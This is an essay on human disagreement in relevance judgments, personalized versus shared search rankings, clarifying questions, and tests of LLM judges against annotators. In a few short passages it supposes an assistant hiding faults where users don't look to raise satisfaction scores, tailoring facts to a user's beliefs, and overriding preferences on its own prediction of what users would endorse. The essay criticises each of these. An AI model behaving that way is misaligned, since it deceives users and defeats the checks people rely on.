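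The result on divided items is weaker evidence against reasoning models than it appears. The true share on those items always lies between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered 50 percent would never be off by more than 0.17. Every group of language models, with or without reasoning, had an average gap between 0.19 and 0.29. The test therefore favors forecasts near 50 percent, and a reasoning model could score worse because its forecasts are further from 50 percent, even if it is no worse at spotting disputes. Reasoning also did not always hurt, since reasoning models had smaller average gaps than chat models without step-by-step prompting on four of the five datasets when the prompt contained no examples.

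Small models trained on thousands of items, each labelled by several people, beat the best language models on most of the datasets. For relevance, such a model could be trained on the crowdsourced judgments of newspaper articles that Inel and colleagues collected, which include seven labels per pair. But like any model trained on soft labels, it would learn the combined effect of slips, unclear grades and different standards.

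### One adapter per assessor

Training on one person's labels avoids this mixing of people. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues started with monoT5, a passage-ranking model. They froze it and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on one assessor's yes-or-no labels for one topic. They deliberately let the adapter overfit, since it only has to copy that person's judgments on that topic. The adapter then labels documents the assessor never saw, so researchers can score newer search systems fairly.

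Gienapp and colleagues found that 128 labels per topic were enough to produce system rankings that had a Spearman correlation above 0.94 with the original rankings. (Like tau, Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical.) Human labels account for part of that correlation, because the adapters only filled in the missing labels. The advantage over prompted models depended on how many results the score covered. With 128 labels, the correlation for nDCG over ten results was 0.84, no better than the best prompted models. Over 50 results it was 0.96, compared with at most 0.87 for prompted models.

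In Gienapp and colleagues' experiment, adapters matched the assessor's labels much better than prompted models did, and giving the prompted models eight of her labels as examples brought no consistent improvement. They say that adapters preserve the assessor's perspective. But each topic had one assessor, so the experiment can't show whether an adapter learned her particular view or only what any careful reader would think once the topic was clear.

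A model can agree with one assessor on most passages without learning how that assessor's judgments differ from other people's. Suppose assessors A and B judge 100 test passages without any slips and agree on 80. An adapter trained on A's labels might learn only what the two have in common. It would then match A's labels on those 80 passages and on about half of the other 20, which is about 90 of the 100.

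| What the adapter learned | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| Only what A and B share | 90% | 90% |
| A's own view | 100% | 80% |

An adapter trained on assessor A's labels can agree with A on 90 percent of passages without having learned anything specific to A. A second-assessor test would compare the adapter's agreement with A to its agreement with another assessor, B. It should also include an adapter trained on B's labels, since the first adapter could match A better only because B makes more mistakes. If each adapter agrees more often with its own assessor on the passages where A and B disagree, both have learned something specific to their assessors.

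The adapters might have learned only that assessor A is stricter than assessor B. To check, researchers could have each adapter rank the passages and accept as many as the assessor it is tested against did. If an adapter still matched its own assessor better, that advantage would reflect which passages she prefers rather than how many she accepts. The preference could still come from her reading of an ambiguous query or a mistake she repeats, so both assessors should judge from the same full description of the searcher's need.

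An earlier experiment covered half of this design. *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy* (2013) trained classifiers on one assessor's labels and tested them against the labels of another, whose judgments counted as authoritative. These classifiers made significantly worse yes-or-no decisions than classifiers trained on the authoritative assessor's own labels. Their rankings suffered less, although a reader would have had to go 25 percent deeper to find as many relevant documents. This suggests that classifiers learn something specific to an assessor, including her threshold for relevance. But the non-authoritative assessors may also have made more errors, and a test in only one direction can't rule that out.

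Cormack and Grossman note that systems that learn from an assessor's feedback have reportedly achieved well over 65 percent recall and 65 percent precision, the level at which Voorhees's assessors matched one another. This is another sign that a model can learn more than the written request conveys. However, Voorhees's assessors worked from the request alone. A second person who studied 128 of the first assessor's labels might match her as well as an adapter does.

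Researchers already have labels for the full test. Parry and colleagues added two new assessors per topic to TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, and Gienapp and colleagues trained adapters on 29 of its topics. The collection has only about 215 judged passages per topic, and the new assessors skipped many of the irrelevant ones, so training on 128 labels would leave few disputed passages for the test. Training on 64 would leave more. Adapters trained on 64 labels agreed with the assessor as well as those trained on 128 did on the 2020 collection.

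## Should relevance be judged for one person or for the group?

An adapter trained on one assessor's labels is a good standard only if a search engine should serve that assessor's idea of relevance. A search engine could be designed to give each person their own best ranking, or to give everyone the single ranking that scores best on average. These goals are the same when everyone wants the same documents, but otherwise any shared ranking puts some people at a disadvantage.

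### Two users and two documents

Suppose two people type "jaguar top speed". One wants only document A, about the animal, and the other wants only document B, about the car. A personal ranking gives each person the right document at rank 1, for an nDCG of 1. A shared ranking has to put one document at rank 2, which lowers the nDCG for the person who wants it to 1/log₂3, or 0.63.

| Ranking | User who wants A | User who wants B | Mean |
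|---|---|---|---|
| A then B for both | 1 | 0.63 | 0.815 |
| B then A for both | 0.63 | 1 | 0.815 |
| Each user's own | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap of 0.185 is the most that personalization can add to the best shared ranking. If n users each want a different document, the mean score under a shared ranking is

(1/n) × (1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + … + 1/log₂(n + 1))

If each user wants a different result, a personal ranking would give each of them an nDCG of 1, but the best shared ranking gives a mean of 0.71 for three users, 0.55 for six and 0.45 for ten. The gap is much smaller when most people agree. If nine users want A and one wants B, putting A first and B second gives a mean of 0.96. A developer who looked only at the mean would see little to fix, although the user who wants B scores 0.63.

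### The potential for personalization

*Potential for Personalization* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2010) named this gap and measured it with 125 Microsoft employees. Participants chose queries from their own recent searches or from lists that included "bread recipes" and "toilet train dog". For each query, they rated about 40 web results as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally. This produced 699 sets of ratings for 119 different queries, 17 of which had at least six raters.

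The researchers built the best shared ranking for a query by adding up everyone's ratings of each result and sorting the results by total. They then scored this ranking against each person's ratings. The gap between the ranking and individuals' ratings grew as they added people, up to groups of six. They also estimated relevance from clicks and from how closely results resembled the files on people's computers, which allowed groups of up to 23. With these measures the gap kept growing, but more slowly.

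Two people who want partly different results may lose very little by sharing one ranking. For the query "slr digital camera", one user wanted four of the top ten results and another wanted three, with two in common. The best shared ranking scored 0.97 for the first user and 0.96 for the second. The search engine's actual ranking scored lower, at 0.52 and 0.23 according to the paper, although the paper's formula and listed ratings seem to yield about 0.88 and 0.65. On either set of figures, the best shared ranking would have brought most of the possible improvement on this query.

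*Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search*, by Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, describes an earlier pilot with 15 participants and 131 queries that supports the same conclusion. Measured by discounted cumulative gain (nDCG before the final division), the best shared rankings improved on the search engine's by 23 percent and the best personal rankings by 38 percent. The best shared rankings therefore scored about 89 percent as high as the best personal ones (1.23/1.38). But no more than nine people, all from one company, rated any query, so a shared ranking would probably serve the general public less well.

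The average also hides large differences between queries. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, report that for some queries everyone wants the same thing, while for others people want very different things. Personalization helps little with the first kind.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Teevan and colleagues divide gains by the logarithm of the rank, without adding 1 first. If the logarithm is to base 2, ranks 1 and 2 count equally, so the users who want documents A and B would both score 1 under a shared ranking. The gap would disappear, although one of them would still have to skip a useless result.

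### People who say they want the same thing

Much of the variation comes from ambiguous queries. When participants in the pilot wrote down what they wanted from the query "cancer", their answers ranged from treatments for the disease to the star sign. But people who described the same need also gave different ratings. Three participants said they wanted information about the company Microsoft. Of the top 50 results, 31 were wanted by at least one of them, but only six of those 31 got the same rating from at least two of them. The company's home page was the only result that all three wanted equally.

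Overall, these three agreed on 62 percent of ratings, compared with 56 percent for all the queries that several people rated. The 62 percent makes their agreement look stronger than it was, because much of it comes from the 19 results that none of them wanted.

Teevan and colleagues attribute this apparent difference of perspective to vague descriptions. Someone who writes "information about Microsoft" could want a job there, the share price or help with a program. Participants often repeated the query with little added. One turned "UW" into "information about UW", which leaves it unclear whether the W stands for Washington or Wisconsin. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how many of the differences would have remained with full descriptions.

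Sirotkin (2012), in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, tested more directly how well other people's judgments can substitute for a user's own. His raters were 31 students, who contributed 42 queries and described the need behind each. They compared two lists of results, one in a search engine's order and one shuffled, and said which they preferred. They also graded individual results from 1 to 6. Sirotkin calculated scores such as nDCG from the grades and checked how often the user preferred the higher-scoring list. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 0.50.

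The best score was about 0.92 with the user's own grades and 0.80 with the average of other people's grades. Other people's grades therefore provided about 70 percent of the improvement over guessing that the user's own grades did (0.30 out of 0.42).

All the graders had read the description of the need, so different readings of the bare query can't explain the whole drop. Some descriptions may have been too vague, and some users may have had different standards. A user who misunderstood a page might also have made the same mistake when grading it and when comparing the lists, which would make the user's own grades look like better predictors. Random slips are a less likely explanation, because averaging several people's grades should reduce them.

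The figures are rough because users had a preference in only about 110 of the 147 comparisons, and both scores are the best from many combinations of measure, number of results and threshold. A shuffled list is also easy to beat, and other people's grades might predict a user's choice between two good rankings less accurately.

Neither study shows how much of the gap is ambiguity and how much is perspective. An experiment could estimate this by predicting each searcher's preferences from four sets of grades:

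1. Other people grade the results after seeing only the query.
2. They grade them after reading the searcher's description.
3. They grade them after questioning the searcher until nothing about the need is unclear.
4. The searcher grades the results again a month later.

If different groups produced the first three sets, the improvement from the first to the third would show how much ambiguity context can resolve. Any further improvement with the fourth would come from perspective, knowledge that only the searcher has, or mistakes the searcher repeats. Sirotkin's experiment had the second set and a version of the fourth without the delay. A fair amount of disagreement seems to remain in the second set, as it did when Wakeling and colleagues gave outsiders the searchers' own descriptions.

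The difference between ambiguity and perspective also affects what a search engine should store about a user. Ambiguity is specific to each search, since someone who types "jaguar" to find the animal today may want the car next week. A profile built from months of searches could therefore point to the wrong meaning, while a clarifying question or the previous query would help. A perspective, such as distrust of figures without a source, is more likely to stay the same across searches, so a long-term profile could include it.

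### Shared facts and personal goals

Some researchers object to treating relevance as a matter of individual psychology. The information scientist Birger Hjørland holds that something is relevant to a task if it "increases the likelihood of accomplishing the goal" that the task implies. *A rejoinder to Nicolaisen's refutation of Hjørland's relevance definition* (Hjørland, 2017) defends this definition as a move from individual beliefs towards knowledge that a community establishes through research and criticism. For example, vitamin C is relevant to curing scurvy, whatever a patient thinks of it. A search engine that learned to hide pages about vitamin C from a sceptical patient would match his opinion but would not help him get well.

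One of Hjørland's medical examples is a dispute about mammography, in which two reviews of the research reached opposite conclusions about whether screening prevents deaths from breast cancer. Both sides agreed that screening was relevant if it prevented deaths, so their disagreement was about a fact. A search engine would not resolve it by giving each reader the answer they preferred.

The other example concerns Ritt Bjerregaard, a former Danish minister, who refused preventive chemotherapy after a cancer operation. According to her doctor, she had a 20 percent risk of a new cancer, which the treatment could reduce by 5 percent. She didn't dispute the figures, but she didn't want to spend most of a year as a patient. The treatment was relevant to the goal of surviving above all else, but not to her goal of living well in the time she had left. Hjørland accepts that when a goal is unclear,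 somebody has to clarify it before judging relevance.

His definition therefore allows a lot of personalization. A ranking for Bjerregaard could put pages about life during treatment first, as long as it showed her the same survival figures that other patients saw. Her disagreement with a doctor who assumed that she wanted to survive at any cost counts as ambiguity, because she could resolve it by stating her goal. If assessors had to choose one ranking for all patients, weighing survival against quality of life would be a question of perspective.

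Hjørland was replying to *The problem of probability*, in which Nicolaisen attacked the definition. As Hjørland presents the argument, Nicolaisen thought nobody can derive a general probability from a limited number of observations. If probability instead means how strongly people believe something, the definition works only when everyone agrees, which is rare. Hjørland answers that this confuses what relevance means with how to measure it. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who needs relevance labels while the experts still disagree. A majority vote among them is evidence about which treatment works, but the majority can be wrong.

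People may also learn shared facts better from shared rankings. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which people search one after another for the answer to a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Each website supports one of two answers and is more likely to be right than wrong. Every click moves a site up the ranking for later searchers. If people's clicks favour correct sites strongly enough, a shared ranking pools what they know. Personalization weakens this effect because each searcher benefits less from other people's clicks. It can also lead fairly similar people to read different sites and become more divided.

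Germano and Sobbrio's model assumes that the question has the same right answer for everyone. They note that a suitable personalized ranking might clearly do better than a shared one when people care about different things, as they do when choosing a restaurant. Shared rankings can also spread false claims in the model. When only a few sites give an answer, the people who want it concentrate their clicks on those sites, which then rise and attract more readers. If clicks are a poor enough guide to the truth, people learn more from a random order than from one based on popularity.

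A shared ranking also makes it easier to hold a search engine to account, because a journalist or regulator who repeats a query can see what other people saw. Similarly, giving one senior lawyer authority over a legal review lets everyone know which standard applies. But a ranking that is open to inspection can still be unfair if it fails the same minority every time. Personal rankings can also be inspected if the search engine records what it changed and lets users switch personalization off.

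### Learning about one person

The potential for personalization assumes that each person's preferences are already known. Teevan and colleagues built a real system that used the contents of each participant's computer and the websites the participant had visited. When they tested it on the 699 sets of ratings, it achieved much less than that potential.

| Basis of the ranking | Mean nDCG |
|---|---|
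| Contents of the person's computer | 0.47 |
| Websites the person had visited | 0.53 |
| Ordinary web ranking | 0.57 |
| All three combined | 0.59 |

Ranking by personal information alone did worse than the ordinary ranking, but combining the two did slightly better than the ordinary ranking alone. This is partly because the ordinary ranking also drew on other evidence, such as links between pages. But noise in personal data can be enough to produce the same pattern.

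Suppose a person's view of a page differs from the group's average by an amount with a variance of V. A profile estimates that difference with an independent error of variance N. Relying on the group's average alone gives an error variance of V, and relying fully on the profile gives N. The best estimate moves only part of the way from the group's average towards the profile's prediction, by the fraction

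w = V / (V + N)

If V is 0.10 and N is 0.30, w is 0.25. The error variance is then VN / (V + N), or 0.075, which is lower than 0.10 for the group alone or 0.30 for the profile alone. As the system learns more about somebody, N falls and w rises. A user the system knows nothing about gets the group's ranking. Teevan and colleagues suggest a similar system that would draw on the individual first, then on groups with similar interests, and finally on everybody.

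They also gave their system to 170 employees for five weeks. People clicked on results in a special area of the page 5.5 percent of the time when the results were personalized and 4.3 percent when they were ordinary web results. This is weak evidence that personalization helped, because the two groups of searches differed from the start. Most of the searches that showed ordinary results did so because the user's profile hardly matched the query.

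Even direct ratings from the user are noisy. In *You can't see what you can't see*, Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) had 30 New Zealand officials each run two work-related searches under one personalized condition and two that were more anonymous, then rate the top ten results. When the same page appeared in two of a participant's lists, the two ratings differed in 16 to 20 percent of cases. A system that learned from a single rating would therefore often learn a judgment that the user would soon change.

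Lai and Luczak-Roesch put more weight on their finding that personalized search can miss up to 20 percent of the relevant information. They counted results that participants found relevant in an anonymous list but that were missing from the personalized one. Two different lists will usually each leave out something useful, so the count doesn't show that the personalized list was worse. For the first query, participants rejected an average of 2.6 of ten personalized results, compared with 3.8 in the most anonymous condition. That condition also used a different search site and browser, which may account for some of the difference.

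Most of the officials did not know that personalization might affect their searches. Somebody who needs every relevant document could reasonably object to not knowing this, even if personalized lists are better on average. In *Beyond the Commons*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz propose letting people control how much personalization they receive.

### Several perspectives in one list

A shared ranking can better serve people who want different things if it covers more of what they want. If a search engine returns document A and leaves out B, the two "jaguar" users score 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.50. Adding B at rank 2 raises the mean to 0.815. This is 63 percent of the improvement that personal rankings would bring, and it requires no information about either user. Intent-aware evaluation, which weights each reading of a query by how common it is, also rewards including both documents.

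Current retrieval models often don't cover the different perspectives on a question by themselves. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *MULTI3IR*, collected 104,916 open-ended questions from the Stack Exchange websites, such as "Why are so few foods blue?" They used a language model to extract about five perspectives per question from the posted answers. For the food question, one perspective is why blue pigments are rare in nature and another is how people perceive blue food. They then measured the share of each question's perspectives that were supported by at least one retrieved text or image.

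Three recent retrieval models concentrated on one dominant perspective per question. Their first ten results covered at most 29 percent of the perspectives, or 40 percent when a language model judged whether each result supported a perspective. When the researchers searched with descriptions of the perspectives instead of the original question, coverage measured without the language model's judgments rose by 16 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. The collection therefore contained documents supporting more of the perspectives, but the models did not retrieve them when the question left those perspectives implicit.

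Song and colleagues' remedy, SPIN, searches with several versions of a query. It creates them by adding small learned changes to the model's internal representation of the question, then takes results from each version in turn. SPIN covered substantially more perspectives, and training it required only descriptions of those perspectives, with no relevance labels for documents.

The benchmark probably makes variety look more necessary than it is on the web, because Song and colleagues kept only documents that supported a single perspective on a question, which left almost no articles that cover several. Their "perspectives" are also parts of a full answer, all of which one reader might want, rather than different people's settled views of what is relevant. A list of results could explain both the chemistry and the psychology of blue food and still satisfy only readers who accept unsourced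 claims. To serve readers with different standards, a search engine would have to vary the kind of evidence as well as the subject.

The choice is harder for an assistant that writes one answer instead of listing ten results. If it takes "jaguar top speed" to be about the animal, somebody who meant the car gets nothing useful. It can ask which speed the user wants or give both, which adds only a few words when the question is short and factual. For an open-ended question with five perspectives, covering all of them could make the answer tedious, so knowing something about the reader helps more.

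A person's earlier labels were far more useful than demographic details to the winning system in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. The tasks did not involve search, but the result suggests that an assistant would learn more from the answers a user has accepted and rejected than from the user's age or nationality.

Those reactions also show what the user already believes, so an assistant that learns from them might adjust the facts it gives to fit those beliefs. Developers could test for this by giving an assistant the histories of a user who trusts mammography and a user who doesn't, and asking it the same question about screening with each history. The answers could differ in length, vocabulary and the concerns they address first, but they should give the same estimate of how many deaths screening prevents.

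## Which disagreement should an AI system reproduce?

An assistant that learns from a user's past judgments can learn the user's mistakes as well as their standards. Which judgments it should reproduce depends on why people disagree and on what the assistant is meant to do with their views.

### Acting, predicting and showing

A system can act on a view, for example by ranking unsourced pages lower for someone who distrusts them. It can predict how many people hold the view, for example by forecasting that four in ten readers will reject an unsourced page. Or it can show uncertainty, for example by telling the reader that a page gives no source for its figure.

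A system that reproduces a disagreement accurately can serve users worse than one that ignores it. Suppose 60 percent of people who type "jaguar top speed" mean the animal and 40 percent mean the car. A system that picks a meaning at random in those proportions reproduces the split, but it gives users the answer they want only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A system that always picks the animal would be right 60 percent of the time.

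*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses a related distinction from research on pluralism in AI. Under distributional pluralism, a system predicts people's answers by giving each one about as often as people do. Under Overton pluralism, it shows several reasonable answers in one reply. Neither approach determines which answer to act on for a particular person.

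The table gives the position that the rest of this section argues for.

| Source of disagreement | Act on it? | Predict it? | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Only to forecast behaviour | Point out what the person may have missed |
| Ambiguity | Only on the reading this user means | Yes, as the share of users with each reading | Yes, while the meaning is unclear |
| Perspective | Yes, for the person or group served, with some exceptions | Yes | Yes, when one answer must serve people who differ |

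### Slips and second thoughts

A system that serves someone should follow what that person would endorse on reflection. An assessor who rejects a page because she missed its last paragraph would not want a search engine to hide similar pages from her.

What people accept can be a poor guide to what they would endorse. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. One plan, for example, took two weeks to install a lock that was needed within one. The researchers later explained each violation and asked whether participants had noticed it. Participants who said they had missed the violation had kept the faulty paragraph 92 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who said they had noticed it. These figures rely on memory,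 but they suggest that a system trained on acceptances would learn to break requirements.

Simulated users seem to be a counterexample, because developers who test a search system on them need them to make mistakes. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered a system's questions about a particular product they were looking for, and 12 to 17 percent of their answers contradicted the product's description. Some of those answers may have been reasonable opinions, but a simulated user who is always right will still make such a system look better than it is.

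Simulated users also need to make mistakes where people make them. In half of the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before answering. Participants accepted 60 percent of answers with a violation in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43 percent of answers with a violation elsewhere. A simulated user that made mistakes at random would not reproduce this difference.

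The rule against copying slips still holds here because a simulated user predicts behaviour and doesn't serve anyone. But training an assistant to maximise the simulated user's satisfaction would be a mistake, because the assistant could earn a higher score by hiding its faults where people tend not to look.

Reflection that changes a view is a harder case. Suppose a reader accepts unsourced pages until she learns that several figures she relied on were wrong, and then starts insisting on sources. She would now withdraw her earlier labels, but she hadn't misread anything, and the labels were right by the standard she held at the time. A change of mind also isn't always an improvement. People sometimes give up reasonable views because they are tired or someone presses them, as may have happened in the second round of *VariErr NLI*.

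An assistant can't know where someone's reflection will end, and if it acted on its own prediction, it could justify overriding almost any preference. A more modest policy is for the assistant to point out facts, such as a paragraph the person missed or a figure that proved wrong, but apply the person's present standard until they change it.

### When should a system ask?

A system needs to detect the possible readings of an ambiguous request before it can choose between them. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised the majority of ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they almost always answered it, and none asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time. These are old models, so current ones may ask more often. Many of the ten also called clear questions ambiguous,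 so asking for clarification every time they did so would have interrupted people needlessly.

Some ambiguity doesn't matter to the user. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives the example of "seniority", which could refer to age, rank or joining date. It defines a user's preferences as only the choices the user cares about, and any reasonable assumption will do for the rest. A system should therefore ask for clarification only when the possible meanings lead to answers that differ in ways this user cares about, and when the intended meaning isn't clear from context, such as the previous search.

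Clarifying questions help when a request lacks something important. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with 518 detailed requests based on real Baidu searches and removed details such as the time or place. A model then asked up to three questions, a second model answered them from the original request, and a third rewrote the query for a search agent. One question improved the results for every model tested, and more questions generally improved them further. But models often asked about the region when the original request didn't specify one, so the answers added no information. The test can't show when asking is a waste of time, because details had been deliberately removed from every request and the simulated user was never impatient.

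With real users, the quality of a clarifying question matters a great deal. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web for tasks such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue the person meant, and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People did better and were more satisfied when the system showed only good questions than when it always showed a question. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) found that even middling questions did harm.

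*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports that dissatisfaction was 16.6 percent lower in web searches where people used a clarification panel than in the search engine's overall traffic. This is weaker evidence because people chose whether to use the panel, and those who did may have been doing different kinds of searches.

Asking can also make a system less accurate if people answer unreliably. Suppose 90 percent of users mean the animal, and 15 percent of answers to "animal or car?" are wrong. A system that always follows the answer is right 85 percent of the time, whereas one that never asks and assumes the animal is right 90 percent of the time. When someone answers "car", the chance that they mean it is only

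(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.39

Few people would get such a simple question wrong so often, though they might if it concerned an unfamiliar technical distinction. Asking for clarification also doesn't help if the system can't use the reply well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn conversations.

A good clarifying question may also lead people to spend less time checking the answer. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied, but they spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not been asked anything. They also accepted 52 percent of the flawed answers unchanged, compared with 39 percent in the other group. Part of this increase was probably justified, because the answers they reviewed followed preferences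 they had just stated, while the other group received options chosen at random. People who had been asked questions also accepted more of the correct answers (76 versus 61 percent), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they identified the violation. The questions clearly reduced checking time, but it is less clear that they made people miss more errors.

A system can cover several readings instead of asking. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to list up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. For "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one reading applies the budget to both genres and the other only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for each valid answer it found on ambiguous requests and penalized it for adding spurious ones on clear requests. The model covered more valid answers than the methods it was compared with.

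Saparina and Lapata note that annotators who disagree supply the multiple answers this training needs. For relevance, someone would first have to remove the annotators' errors. Otherwise, training could reward the model for inventing an interpretation that justifies an annotator's mistake.

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) compared listing the possible readings of a database request with asking for clarification, using simulated users who each had one reading in mind. When one request in five was ambiguous, listing the readings took about 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking did, and about 15 fewer than giving a single answer. Counting turns doesn't measure the effort of reading a longer reply.

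### Whose view counts?

If annotators still disagree once the request is clear and errors have been removed, the system should match the judgment of the person it serves, or that of the relevant population if it must give everyone the same answer. Developers often choose that population unintentionally when they hire annotators.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair judged by two experts and two crowd workers. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the two groups still gave different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Both groups' labels nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha estimates that switching from one group's labels to the other's would change a ranking of six chatbots with a probability of 0.28, and a ranking of ten,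 where scores are closer together, with a probability of 0.86.

The opposite winners don't prove that experts and crowd workers hold different views. Suppose that on every comparison, 82 percent of people prefer the same answer, whether or not they are experts. Two pairs of people who each agree among themselves would then choose opposite winners about 9 percent of the time:

2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 0.088

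A fairer test would regroup the same four people into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker. If the mixed pairs produced opposite winners just as often, expertise would not explain the disagreement.

Jha's results for LLM judges are better evidence that the groups differ. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. If the groups were interchangeable, the models should have agreed with both about equally often. The groups may differ in their standards or only in how many mistakes they make. Either way, anyone reporting that an LLM judge agrees with people should specify which group they mean.

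This also limits what we can infer from the comparison of 13 models with three researchers on political texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models, which is plausible for applying a written codebook. But the three researchers were doctoral students at one university, so a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that it would match patients, engineers or teenagers judging what is useful to them.

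The group whose judgments an AI system should reproduce depends on the system's purpose, and sometimes on which part of the judgment is involved. For a public website about medicines, pharmacologists are better judges of whether a page gives the correct dose, and patients are better judges of whether they can understand it. Combining both groups' labels into one vote would let patients outvote pharmacologists on the dose, or pharmacologists outvote patients on clarity.

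Some stable views should not influence what a system does. An assessor who always confuses two species of tree has a stable view, but it is based on a mistake. A recruiter might consistently judge women's applications less relevant to engineering jobs, and might give reasons for it. A system that audits hiring should predict this view, but a system that ranks applicants should not act on it, because doing so would harm other people. Someone who wants only sourced pages in their own results does not harm others, so a personal ranking can follow that preference even if hardly anyone shares it.

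When one user in ten holds a preference, a shared ranking could give that preference a tenth of the weight or guarantee it a place among the first ten results. A tenth of the weight may never change the order. Labels can show how many people hold the preference, but choosing between these policies also requires a judgment about fairness.

### How much overlap is enough?

Developers often compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Suppose two people share a view and each independently enters the wrong yes-or-no label 10 percent of the time. They agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that shares their view and makes no errors agrees with each of them 90 percent of the time. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other by removing only their errors.

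The same figures can also fail to show the loss of an entire perspective. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on a set of disputed pages 90 percent of a large population holds one view and 10 percent holds the opposite, and the model always gives the majority's answer.

| | Shared view, 10% slips | Two views, no slips |
|---|---|---|
| Two random people agree | 82% | 82% |
| Model agrees with a random person | 90% | 90% |
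| Model agrees with each individual | 90% with everyone | 100% with the majority, 0% with the minority |

Only the last row separates the two cases, so researchers need to know who gave each label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares a model with each annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

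1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the absent annotator.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Give the model an allowance for being cheaper, then test whether its figure is significantly higher than the annotator's figure minus the allowance. If so, the model wins.
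4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed when given a suitable prompt. The result depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost more. In their data, almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3, and almost every model failed with one below 0.05.

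This test would not detect the lost minority in the table. When a member of the majority is left out, the model ties with that person on every page, and the allowance turns the ties into a win. When a member of the minority is left out, the model wins easily. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "relevant" and "not relevant", a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score. They suggest changes for subjective tasks and call for other ways to check whether a model represents a range of opinions.

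The original test also requires the same people to label many items, which crowd workers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures agreement before and after with Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 percent.

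Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about search. Models passed in 35 percent of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47 percent with the best prompt for each. One set of photographs had known answers, so they could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test therefore seems good at detecting a model that makes more errors than people.

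Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for differences of view. One runs the test separately within each group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

The second variant needs no group labels. It also rejects a model that raises agreement too much, since the model could be hiding differences between people. But it would also reject a model that removed only errors. In both columns of the table above, two people disagree 18 percent of the time, and the model disagrees with a person 10 percent of the time. Replacing one of three people with the model lowers the average disagreement between pairs to (18 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 12.7 percent, a fall of about 30 percent. In both cases, the ordinary test would pass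 the model and the second variant would reject it. Testing within groups can distinguish the two cases, but only if researchers know who belongs to the minority. None of these tests can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share.

Repeat judgments would give a more direct measure, because they provide an estimate of an assessor's error rate, e. If she slips at random on 10 percent of documents, a model that captured her view completely would match 90 percent of her labels. For a model that matches a share a of them, the correction for slips in soft labels also gives the share of documents on which the model has her settled view:

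m = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

A model that matches 80 percent of her labels therefore matches her settled view on (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 88 percent of the documents. Her random slips can't explain the disagreement on the other 12 percent. If she and the model have both received a full description of the searcher's need, most of the ambiguity should also be gone. Her reasons for those labels could then help show whether she has a different standard or one of them keeps making the same mistake.

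The sufficient value of m depends on how the model is used. A judge that only ranks search systems can miss many of an assessor's views if the misses don't favour one system, but a personal search engine hides a useful page each time it wrongly rejects one. The average over assessors isn't enough to evaluate a model, because a model can average 88 percent by reproducing every assessor's view on 88 percent of documents, or by reproducing nine assessors' views on 96 percent and the tenth's on only 16 percent.
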